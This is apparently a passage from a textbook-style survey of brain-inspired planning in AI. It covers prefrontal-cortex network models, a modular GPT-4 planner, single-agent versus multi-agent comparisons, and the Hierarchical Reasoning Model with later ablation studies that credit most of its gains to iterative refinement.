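The planners in the previous section worked in one simulated world at a time, whereas people can plan almost anything, from a meal to a house move. Damage to the prefrontal cortex takes away much of this ability, so some designers build AI systems with separate modules for the jobs this region seems to do. In 2005 a small network of this kind learned rules it could apply to new stimuli, and in 2023 a planner made of six GPT-4 modules solved puzzles that GPT-4 alone mostly failed. However, newer language models solve many such puzzles without the modules, and splitting work among several agents seldom helps when a single agent gets the same amount of computation.

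### What prefrontal damage spares and impairs

People with prefrontal damage often speak fluently and keep their general knowledge, and some can state a rule correctly while failing to follow it. This problem shows up in the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape, size or number and has to discover the right rule by trial and error. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning. According to *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control* (Rougier, Noelle and colleagues, 2005), patients with frontal damage usually find the first rule but keep using it after the change, an error called perseveration.

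Another test for frontal damage is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and many of them seem to lead away from the goal. *Language models and psychological sciences* reports that GPT-3.5 also did badly on a text version of this puzzle.

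The psychologist Tim Shallice explained the pattern with two systems. One runs routine actions almost automatically, while the other, a supervisory system, takes over when a task is new or complex and requires a strategy (*Executive Functioning in Schizophrenia*). Badre (2024), in *Cognitive Control*, describes two central abilities, choosing new behaviour to suit the context and monitoring that behaviour to adjust it.

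Researchers have linked parts of planning to particular brain areas. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobe, seems to detect conflict, such as the mismatch between a word and its ink colour in the Stroop task. The orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, helps predict and evaluate outcomes, and the front of the prefrontal cortex helps break down tasks and coordinate the parts. University of Cambridge's *What's going on in our brains when we plan?* describes evidence that the prefrontal cortex mentally tries out actions on a map stored in the hippocampus.

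### A network that learned its own rules

Earlier models of the prefrontal cortex contained hand-written rules, but Rougier and colleagues wanted a network to develop rules from experience. Their stimuli varied along five dimensions, such as colour, size and shape, each with four possible values. The network learned four tasks: naming a feature, judging whether two stimuli matched, and picking the smaller or the larger value. In every task, only one dimension mattered at a time, and it stayed the same for 200 trials.

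The network had 115 ordinary hidden units and 30 "prefrontal" units that could hold their activity from one trial to the next. A gate modelled on dopamine signals controlled these prefrontal units. When a reward was better than expected, the gate stabilised their current pattern of activity. When an expected reward did not arrive, the gate released the pattern so that another could form.

Suppose colour is the relevant dimension. The stimuli change from red to blue to green, but the prefrontal pattern stays the same, so the active units become connected to all the colours. The gate also suppresses whichever units were active during a mistake. A unit tied to both colour and shape is active during many mistakes, because one of its two dimensions is usually irrelevant, and its connections weaken. Each unit therefore tends to settle on a single dimension. Rougier and colleagues measured this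 with

$$d_i = \frac{\max_k |w_i \cdot t_k|}{\sum_k |w_i \cdot t_k|}$$

Here $w_i$ contains the output weights of unit $i$, scaled to a standard length, and $t_k$ is the pattern of weights that would represent dimension $k$ perfectly. A unit devoted to one dimension scores 1, and a unit equally connected to all five scores 0.2. The designers built in the gate and the separate layer, but the division of the layer into rules emerged on its own.

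To test generalisation, the researchers left out one value on four of the dimensions when they trained each task. The network therefore saw only $3^4 \times 4 = 324$ of the 1,024 possible stimuli in that task. They then compared it on the rest with six other networks that had the same number of units:

- a network with one undivided hidden layer
- the same network with connections among all its hidden units
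- the same network with a connection from each hidden unit to itself
- a simple recurrent network, which keeps a copy of its previous hidden activity
- a network with a prefrontal layer that used such copies instead of the gated memory
- the full network without its gate

The full network got about 85% of the new stimuli right and made about a third as many errors as the other versions. Across four of the versions, the average $d_i$ correlated at 0.97 with accuracy on new stimuli. Training on more tasks mattered at least as much as the gate. When the full network trained on two tasks instead of four, with the same number of trials and stimuli, it made more than four times as many errors.

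Removing prefrontal units after training produced errors like those of patients. The network perseverated more on card sorting as the damage increased, and removing 30% of the units slowed colour naming in the Stroop task.

These comparisons controlled for size better than many later studies have, though they matched the number of units and not the number of connections. The main limit is that every task used a rule based on a single dimension, which is the kind the gate favours. Rougier and colleagues do not expect such clear-cut rules to help everywhere, and think face recognition, for example, suits the more overlapping representations of the rest of the cortex.

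### Six modules made from one language model

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, applied the prefrontal division of labour to GPT-4. They had noticed that a language model may plan a route through a door that does not exist, yet recognise the mistake when asked about that door separately. The model seemed to have the necessary skills but fail to coordinate them. Their Modular Agentic Planner therefore gives each skill to a separate copy of the model, with its own instructions and up to three worked examples. The copies have the same weights and receive no further training. *Nature Communications* published the work in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.

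| Module | Job | Suggested brain counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes moves | None given |
| Monitor | Checks moves against the rules | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Forecasts the result of a move | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates the distance to the goal | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Decides whether a goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

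The Predictor has the same job as the learned world models of the previous section, but relies on GPT-4's general knowledge.

The first move of a three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how the modules interact. All the disks start on peg A, and the goal is to move them to peg C.

1. The TaskDecomposer sets a subgoal, which is to leave the large disk on A and put the other two on B.
2. The Actor proposes two moves. Suppose one of them moves the medium disk, which is still under the small one. The Monitor rejects this move and explains why, and the Actor tries again. This loop continues until there are two valid moves or ten rounds have passed. Here the valid moves put the small disk on B or on C.
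3. The Predictor works out the position after each move. The Actor, Monitor and Predictor then repeat their work from both positions, so the search looks two moves ahead.
4. The Evaluator scores the positions at the end of the search, and the planner makes the first move that leads towards the best one. It breaks ties at random.
5. The Orchestrator checks whether the position matches the subgoal. If not, the cycle starts again from step 2. Once it matches, the planner turns to the final goal, and it stops when it reaches that goal or has made ten moves.

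The best first move puts the small disk on C, so that the medium disk can go to B and the small one can then join it. But the Evaluator may miss this. GPT-4 wrote its scoring rule, which adds up how far each disk is from its target height, plus a penalty for each disk on the wrong peg. With the small disk on C and the medium disk on B, the small disk is one level too low and on the wrong peg. With the two disks swapped, the small disk is one level too low and the medium disk is on the wrong peg. Both positions get the same score, although the first is one move from the subgoal and the second is three.

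The planner's failures fit this weakness. In one run it failed 6 of 24 problems, and both the Actor and the Evaluator made mistakes in all six. The TaskDecomposer made mistakes in two of them, and the other three modules made none.

### Results with GPT-4

Mondal and colleagues tested the planner on four kinds of problem. In the graph tasks, it had to find a route through connected rooms described in words, sometimes after a door had closed or the rewards had changed. For the Tower of Hanoi, they replaced the pegs and disks with lists of numbers so that GPT-4 would not recognise the puzzle. They took two tasks from PlanBench, a delivery task called Logistics and a block-stacking puzzle called Mystery Blocksworld, in which everything has a misleading name. StrategyQA consists of questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop.

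The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Step-by-step prompting gives GPT-4 worked examples that include the reasoning. In multi-agent debate, several copies of GPT-4 without specialised roles answer and then respond to one another. The tree-search method, Tree of Thoughts, generates and scores partial solutions.

| Test | Step by step | Debate | Tree search | Modular planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
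| Route to the larger reward | 91 | 73 | 55 | 100 |
| Four-step shortest route | 47 | 39 | 50 | 95 |
| Route after a door changes | 69 | 38 | 33 | 85 |
| Route after rewards change | 54 | 46 | 36 | 48 |
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 42 | 25 | 6 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 5 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Logistics | 17 | 16 | – | 24 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 11 | 7 | – | 27 |
| StrategyQA | 85 | – | 82 | 88 |

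The planner led on every test but one. Three of the graph tasks had only 13 problems each and the three-disk puzzle had 24, so small differences on those tests are weak evidence. The four-disk result is the best evidence of generalisation, because all the worked examples had three disks. GPT-4 without examples solved 11% of the three-disk problems and 2% of the four-disk ones.

The TaskDecomposer's instructions included a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi that psychologists sometimes teach to people. This could have given the planner an unfair advantage, so the researchers also gave the strategy to GPT-4 alone. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's score rose from 42% to 50%, still well short of the planner's 74%.

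For the transfer tests, the worked examples came from a different task. With examples from a small graph, the planner solved 80% of problems on a larger graph, against 65% for step-by-step prompting. With examples from ordinary Blocksworld, it solved 12.2% of Mystery Blocksworld problems against 1.4%, and with examples from the Tower of Hanoi, 6.6% against 0%. In another experiment, the planner solved 8.2% of Mystery Blocksworld problems with no examples, so the Tower of Hanoi examples probably did not help, and the advantage over GPT-4 came from the modules and their instructions.

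Mondal and colleagues also tested the planner on three-disk problems with parts removed. It solved 50% of problems without the TaskDecomposer, 32% without tree search, and 27% without the Monitor. Without the Monitor, 31% of its moves broke the rules, compared with none for the complete planner. They did not test the planner without the Orchestrator, or remove the Predictor and Evaluator separately. The Monitor's large effect shows that checking matters, but a few lines of ordinary code could check this puzzle's two rules as reliably as a language model. When the smaller model Llama3-70B filled every role, the planner solved 50% of problems, compared with 29% for Llama3-70B with step-by-step prompting.

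To reach this performance, the planner called GPT-4 about 149 times for each three-disk problem, while step-by-step prompting called it once. A version that stored and reused answers needed 42 calls and solved 77% of the problems. Tree search is the closest to a matched baseline, with about 46 calls, and it solved only 6%, even when it used the planner's own prompts. The comparisons with step-by-step prompting are not matched for number of calls.

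### Newer models without the modules

The table describes GPT-4, a model from 2023. Since late 2024, companies have sold reasoning models, which are given extra training to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In that text, a single model can propose a move, check it and change course, jobs that the planner assigns to separate modules.

Reasoning models soon passed the planner's scores on similar puzzles. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 53% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without examples, nearly twice the planner's score. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published a widely discussed test of reasoning models on the standard Tower of Hanoi. The models broke down at about eight disks according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and at five or six according to other accounts. Even five disks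 take 31 moves, about twice as many as the hardest four-disk problem the modular planner faced.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) cites an evaluation in which recent models produced valid plans for ordinary Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, but notes that a valid plan may be longer than necessary.

Added structure can still help a newer model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems alone and 91% with a team of agents. The agents translate each problem into a formal planning language and pass it to conventional planning software, so the gain may come more from that software than from dividing the work among language models.

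### Dividing the work when computation is matched

A system of several agents usually does more computation than a single model, which may explain its better scores. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this by giving both the same limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while reasoning. They used questions that require several facts in sequence, and compared a single agent with five designs:

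- a chain of agents that each take one step
- agents that work on separate subtasks in parallel
- agents with different roles, including a sceptic
- a debate
- a group that answers independently while a judge picks the best answer

They expected the single agent to win because agents lose information when they summarise their work for one another. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $C$ is everything a single agent can see and $M$ is a message written from $C$, then a standard theorem guarantees that

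$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. The theorem describes an ideal reader. A real model may overlook facts in a long text, and a good summary can then help it.

Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single agent got 41.8% right with 1,000 thinking tokens, while debate, the best of the five multi-agent designs, got 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the best multi-agent design almost caught up, at 42.3% against 42.6%. The multi-agent designs did better only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, or when the researchers badly corrupted the text. For example, the chain of agents beat the single agent when random tokens replaced 70% of the context.

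Tran and Kiela also cite a 2025 study by Yubin Kim and colleagues, which found that the benefits of multiple agents shrink or reverse as the underlying model improves. Tran and Kiela's experiments covered only text questions, not planning or tool use, and none of their designs had a module that blocks illegal moves, as the Monitor does.

Long tasks are a different matter. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned only the next move and the resulting position. Several calls voted on every move, and voting continued until one answer led by $k$ votes. The system also discarded answers that were too long or badly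 formatted, since these often contained mistakes. If each vote is right with probability $p$, errors are independent and there is one main wrong answer, the chance of finishing $s$ moves without an error is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

With one error in every 1,000 votes, a system without voting would almost certainly fail within a few thousand moves. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The system used a lead of three and made no errors.

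Dividing the work into single moves makes this voting possible, because separate attempts at a long sequence of moves would rarely agree exactly. It also avoids the loss of information that Tran and Kiela describe. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next agent needs only the strategy, the position and the last move, whereas in a question that combines several facts, nobody knows in advance which details will matter later. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* therefore supports dividing a task into steps and correcting errors as they occur, but it gives little support to brain-like specialisation, since the agents all did the same job. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the agents did not have to devise a plan.

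### Whether the executive has to be a separate part

Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scaling* that AI agents will always need an explicit executive layer. They compare large language models to patients with prefrontal damage, who keep their knowledge and fluent speech but cannot carry out a multi-step plan. In their view, more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, will not produce executive control, so engineers would have to build a separate layer that breaks down goals, manages memory and detects errors. They want this layer to run on the user's own device, where it can monitor files and events as they change.

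*Beyond Scaling* is a position paper and does not test this claim. The comparison with patients also assumes that planning fails because a part is missing, but the cause may be a lack of practice. Reasoning models support the second explanation, because they improved at planning through further training, without a separate executive module. Tian and colleagues may therefore be right that pretraining is not enough but wrong that the remedy has to be a separate layer.

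*Planning with Transformers* (2026) is a more direct example of training a network to plan. A transformer trained on planning problems solved every Blocksworld test problem. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 15 disks, it averaged 70% with 35% of the data held out of training. The researchers chose the held-out cases at random from the same range of sizes, so the result shows that the network can handle new cases of a familiar kind, but not that it can solve larger puzzles than those it trained on, as the modular planner sometimes did with four disks.

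An executive can combine built-in and learned parts. The network of Rougier and colleagues had a built-in gate but learned its rules, and the next section describes recurrent networks that learn to plan with a slow module and a fast one. A separate layer also has a practical advantage, regardless of how well the model plans. Engineers can inspect and replace a separate Monitor and ensure that no move goes ahead without its approval, whereas a checking habit learned in training may lapse without warning.

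## Fast and slow recurrent modules and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The planner made from GPT-4 modules divides its work by job, but some designers divide it by speed, pairing a slow module that sets the overall plan with a fast one that works out the details. The best-known example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025. HRM has only 27 million parameters, yet it beat some much larger language models on a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Other researchers later tested its components and found that most of its success came from training the network to refine its own answers, and that the split into slow and fast modules added little.

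### Brain areas that work at different speeds

In 2014 John Murray and colleagues measured how quickly neural activity fluctuates in different parts of the monkey cortex. It fluctuated fastest in sensory areas and more slowly in the prefrontal cortex. This suits the areas' functions, since what a person sees can change several times a second while their goal stays the same for minutes.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took two ideas from the brain: slow areas guide fast ones, and feedback connections let the cortex refine a result repeatedly. They also cite the brain's slow and fast rhythms, but say their modules do not correspond to particular rhythms. *LoopVL* (2026) names several forerunners, including the Clockwork RNN, a recurrent network whose groups of units update at different rates.

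HRM was designed to let a small network carry out long calculations. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. A hard Sudoku may need many more, because the solver has to try a digit, follow its consequences and sometimes backtrack. A recurrent network gets extra steps by running the same layers repeatedly, but its state tends to settle after a few rounds, and further rounds change almost nothing. HRM's slow module is supposed to keep the computation going. Once the fast module has settled on a partial result, the slow module uses it to update its own state, which gives the fast module something new to work on.

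### How the model computes an answer

HRM keeps two states, $z_L$ for the fast, low-level module and $z_H$ for the slow, high-level one. Each holds 512 numbers for every cell of the puzzle. With $\tilde{x}$ as the encoded puzzle, one cycle consists of

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, \tilde{x}) \;\; \text{($T$ times)}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L) \;\; \text{(once)}$$

The modules $f_L$ and $f_H$ are four-layer transformers with the same design but separate weights. The network runs $N$ cycles, and an output layer then computes the answer from $z_H$ alone. In the published experiments, $N$ and $T$ were both 2, so the order of updates was fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow.

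A third loop surrounds these two. Wang and colleagues call the six updates a segment, and the network runs up to 16 segments on each puzzle. Training compares the answer after every segment with the correct one and adjusts the weights. The next segment starts from the final states of the last one. No gradient passes back to earlier segments, so the network learns to improve whatever draft answer a segment starts with. With four layers in each module, 16 segments amount to $4 \times 6 \times 16 = 384$ layers of calculation, as Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out in *Less is More*.

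Even within a segment, the gradient passes through only the last fast update and the last slow one, which saves memory. Wang and colleagues justify this with a theorem about recurrent networks that have settled into a fixed state. The exact gradient then contains the factor

$$(I - J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + J^3 + \dots$$

where $J$ describes how strongly a small change in the current state affects the next one. They keep only the first term, $I$. If the state were a single number and $J$ were 0.1, the exact factor would be 1.11 and the shortcut would be 10% too low. If $J$ were 0.8, the exact factor would be 5, and the shortcut would give a fifth of it. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that the network makes only four updates before it applies the shortcut, and that its states are still changing at that point.

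A halting rule decides how many segments a puzzle gets in training. After each segment, a small output layer estimates the value of stopping, which depends on whether the current answer is right, and the value of continuing. Training moves on to another puzzle when stopping has the higher value, but it sometimes sets a random minimum number of segments so that the network also practises longer runs. Wang and colleagues compare this to how people switch between quick and deliberate thinking. But Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that the released code almost always runs the maximum number of segments at test time, whatever the rule's estimates. Using the rule in testing did no better than running them all.

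### The puzzles and the claims

The hardest of the three tests was ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows two or three coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", and apply it to a new grid. Since the rules differ from task to task, the benchmark measures something closer to learning a new task than to recognising new examples of an old one. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder tasks that often combine several rules.

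HRM receives one input grid and a puzzle identifier, a list of learned numbers that stands for one task. It does not see the example pairs alongside the question, so only the identifier indicates which rule applies, and training has to store that rule in the identifier and the weights. The network therefore has to train on the example pairs of every task it will be tested on, though it does not see the answers to the test questions. Wang and colleagues created more examples by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. At test time HRM answered 1,000 altered versions of each question, undid the alterations and submitted the two most common answers.

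The other tests used 9-by-9 Sudokus and 30-by-30 mazes, with 1,000 training puzzles for each. In the Sudoku test, called Sudoku-Extreme, a solver program had to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times for a recent collection of handmade puzzles. In the mazes, the network had to find the shortest route, which was always more than 110 steps long. New Sudokus and mazes follow the same rules as the training ones, so these tests measure the least demanding kind of generalisation.

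Wang and colleagues reported that HRM solved 40.3% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The language models solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. A plain transformer the size of HRM, trained on 1,000 examples, also failed on both. HRM had trained on thousands of variants of the test tasks, while the language models were given each task for the first time, so the comparison between them was not matched.

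The paper describes HRM's Sudoku results as near-perfect, but the network that reached that level was trained on 3.8 million puzzles. *Less is More* reports that with 1,000 training puzzles, HRM solved 55% of the Sudokus and about 75% of the mazes.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a resemblance to the brain. They measured how many directions each state varied in, using the participation ratio

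$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. If a state varies equally in 10 directions and not at all in others, the ratio is 10. After training on Sudoku, the ratio was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one. In the mouse cortex, higher areas also have higher ratios than sensory ones. The two states of an untrained HRM had almost equal ratios, so the difference emerged in training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and it does not show that the difference helps the network solve anything.

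### The ARC Prize tests

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, published its own tests of HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It roughly reproduced the 41% that HRM's makers had claimed on the public tasks. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which may be somewhat harder than the public ones. ARC Prize would have expected about 10% or less if HRM had merely been fitted to the public set, so the method works on tasks its designers never saw. HRM still had to train on the hidden tasks' example pairs, in a run that took nine hours and cost about $150. It scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

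To find out where the 41% came from, ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system unchanged. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM, and with a single segment the two scored the same. HRM also did more computation than the transformer, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Most of HRM's ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles therefore did not depend on having slow and fast modules.

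The outer loop made a much larger difference. Adding one round of refinement, by going from one segment to two, raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. A network trained with 16 segments but limited to one when answering scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. Learning to correct its own answers apparently taught the network to produce a better first answer. The halting rule added only a few points compared with always running 16 segments.

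ARC Prize also tested how much training on some tasks helped HRM solve others. The original training set contained 960 tasks, including the 400 in the public test. After training on the example pairs of those 400 alone, HRM still scored 31%. The other 560 tasks therefore added only about 10 points, and most of the score came from fitting the examples of each test task. ARC Prize compares this to using gradient descent to write a small program for each task, with the network's weights as the code. People seem to solve these puzzles differently. They apply general ideas such as symmetry and counting, and need only the two or three examples given.

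Some transfer remained even in the 31% result, because the network could learn from the other test tasks. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu had already avoided such transfer by training a separate tiny network on each task, which solved about 20% of them. ARC Prize suspects that HRM would score about the same if trained separately on each task, but did not run the experiment.

Altering the training grids improved scores a great deal, although 300 versions of each task worked nearly as well as 1,000, and 30 came within four points of the best score. The alterations supply the designers' knowledge that a rule stays the same when the grid is rotated or its colours change.

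HRM's success was therefore clearly credited to the wrong component. As Jolicoeur-Martineau notes, the original paper had no ablation table. Wang and colleagues did report that replacing a plain transformer with the two modules and adding adaptive halting more than doubled the ARC score. But that comparison changed two things at once, and ARC Prize's experiments suggest that the repeated refinement produced most of the gain.

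HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had tried giving an earlier version the example pairs instead of a puzzle identifier. They said this worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but identifiers did significantly better on the small amount of real ARC data. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison, and its account includes no response from the developers about the hierarchy.

Ge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on Sudoku. They removed the slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers, keeping the total the same. The simpler network did as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also noticed that HRM's training closely resembles that of diffusion models, the image generators that learn to turn a noisy picture into a clean one. HRM's training can be explained in a similar way, without a theory of brain rhythms,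 as learning to turn a half-finished answer into a finished one.

### Smaller and simpler networks

Jolicoeur-Martineau took the simplification further with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). In this account, $z_H$ is just the current draft of the answer, which the output layer can decode at any time, and $z_L$ is working memory. A single two-layer network updates both. It refines the working memory six times, updates the draft once, and runs this cycle three times. The gradient passes through the entire last cycle.

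TRM had 5 to 7 million parameters, at most about a quarter as many as HRM. It improved on HRM's published scores, from 55% to 87% on Sudoku, 75% to 85% on mazes, 40% to 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5% to 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
| TRM with a single state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut gradient | 56.5% |

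Restoring the shortcut gradient lowered performance the most, removing nearly all of TRM's lead. Separate networks did worse than a shared one despite having twice as many parameters, probably because a larger network can memorise 1,000 puzzles more easily. The best early evidence for separation is that keeping the draft answer and working memory in separate states scored more than 15 points higher than combining them in one, though a single network could update both.

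In *Universal Reasoning Model*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) also dropped the second state. They started from the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design that applies the same layers repeatedly to one state, and added a small convolution that mixes each cell's information with its neighbour's. They reran HRM and TRM for comparison and allowed every model a single answer per task.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku |
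|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 34.4% | 5.4% | 63.9% |
| TRM | 40.0% | 4.6% | 66.8% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 77.6% |

The Sudoku figures for the first two models differ a lot from those in *Less is More*, so scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. A test that held computation constant is more informative. A Universal Transformer that ran four layers eight times solved 40% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, while a plain 32-layer transformer with eight times as many parameters solved 23.75%. Repeating the same layers creates an inductive bias towards solutions that apply one procedure repeatedly, which seems to suit these puzzles. Adding the convolution raised the score by about another eight points.

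### What the repetition does at test time

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, decoded a trained TRM's answer after every recursion step to test whether such networks reason their way to an answer one step at a time. After the first step, the model had solved 38.25% of the tasks, which is 94.4% of its final score of 40.5%. Running it for more steps than it was trained with did not change its score.

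Replacing the puzzle identifier with a blank or random one, while keeping the grids and weights the same, cut accuracy from 40% to zero. A trained TRM thus cannot attempt a task it has no identifier for, however simple the rule, until it trains again. Whatever flexibility the system has therefore lies in its training procedure. In a third test, the network answered each question once instead of voting over 1,000 altered versions, and its score dropped from 40% to 29.25%.

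Later steps do matter on other puzzles. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that HRM's Sudoku answers kept improving over its 16 segments. On mazes, the share of its answers that were valid routes rose from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off at around 93%. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that extra segments at test time helped on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC-AGI.

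### Slow and fast modules without fixed jobs

Rodrigues and Kang also compared HRM with four other networks of similar size on 500 Sudokus. A transformer that repeatedly updated a single state solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM. A version that also shared weights between its layers solved 48.4%, while two networks without this kind of repetition solved almost none. The single-state network's narrow lead is uncertain because Rodrigues and Kang used the same 500 puzzles to pick the best of several saved versions, whereas they tested HRM as its makers had released it. One training epoch later, the single-state network solved only 32.6%. A cautious conclusion is that the two designs perform about equally and that repetition is what matters.

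Changing each module's state while HRM was running showed that, on Sudoku, the slow state held the solution. Freezing the slow state $z_H$ after the first segment lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, whereas freezing the fast state $z_L$ made almost no difference. When the slow state was replaced with one from a different puzzle, HRM began to fill the grid according to that puzzle's clues, and accuracy dropped by 60 points or more. Replacing the fast state in the same way lowered accuracy by at most a few points at the later steps tested.

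On mazes, the two states partly swapped roles. From the fifth segment onwards, copying in another maze's fast state reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points. Copying in the slow state had little effect until the last segment, when it reduced the share by 26 points. The fast state apparently held the route, and the slow state was needed mainly to write it out. However, setting the slow state to zero throughout did more harm on mazes than setting the fast state to zero.

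These results undercut the description of HRM as a planner directing a worker. The designers fixed the modules' speeds and connections, but the modules learned their roles in training, and those roles differed for each puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang think the division is still useful to researchers because it gives them two separate places to intervene.

### Where a difference in speed does help

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, think the slowly changing draft prevents memorisation, which could explain why TRM dropped to 71.9% when it lost its second state. When they trained a plain single-state version, it solved more than 99% of its training Sudokus but only 52.5% to 57.4% of new ones. With two states, a result must pass through the slow state before it reaches the output, which makes it harder for the network to go straight from the puzzle to a memorised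 answer.

They kept the slowness but got rid of the separate states. In their network, every channel $d$ of a single state moves towards the latest output $o_d$ at its own fixed rate:

$$s_d \leftarrow (1 - a_d)\, s_d + a_d\, o_d$$

The rates run from 1 down to 1/49. A channel with a rate of 1 holds only the latest output, while the slowest channel still keeps about 54% of its old value after 30 updates. The network reads all the channels as it works, but the final answer comes only from the slower half. Training also varies the rates at random so that the network cannot depend on their exact values.

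With the same data, parameters and computation as TRM, this network scored 3.8 points higher on Sudoku and 8.4 points higher on a collection of pencil puzzles, and matched TRM on mazes. It also beat TRM's published scores by 5.4 points on the first version of ARC and 0.5 on the second. Glass and colleagues tuned the TRM baseline as carefully as their own design, which makes this one of the better comparisons in the debate. The results suggest that the brain-inspired use of different speeds helps generalisation somewhat, at least when training data are scarce, but that a single network can combine those speeds.

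Other evidence on separate modules is mixed. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), networks with the same number of parameters did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1 when the two speeds shared one module. Separate modules had a small advantage on Sudoku and on the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn cells on and off. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, kept both states and reached 93.7% on Sudoku with 5 million parameters. Their main change was training the states to settle into a stable final value, which HRM's shortcut gradient assumes.

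Researchers have also tried the two-speed design in language models. In *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026), freezing the slow module of a trained model raised its loss from 4.3 to 8.3, so it gave the correct next word about 55 times less probability on average. Like any ablation after training, this shows that the model had come to rely on the module. A single-speed model trained from the start also did worse, but instability early in its training had set it back. *Mimir* (2026) describes a language model of under two billion parameters that scored below chance on multiple-choice questions when it ran one slow cycle instead of the two it had trained with. Its developers conclude only that the model had specialised to its training schedule.

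*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) reports a better-controlled experiment that added only a second state and a two-speed schedule to a looped language model, keeping the number of parameters, the training budget and the number of times the network ran the same. The addition brought no consistent benefit. But this test used one shared module for both speeds, and the researchers were still evaluating a version with separate modules.

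Repetition alone does seem to work at a larger scale. Running a network twice roughly doubles the computation needed to train it, so a looped model has to beat a larger ordinary one to be worthwhile. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Loop the Loopies!* that their 20-billion-parameter model, which has no fast or slow module and runs each layer twice before moving to the next, substantially outperformed an ordinary 30-billion-parameter transformer. They matched the two models on training time, and the looped model performed about 42% more operations.

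### Large general models on the same puzzles

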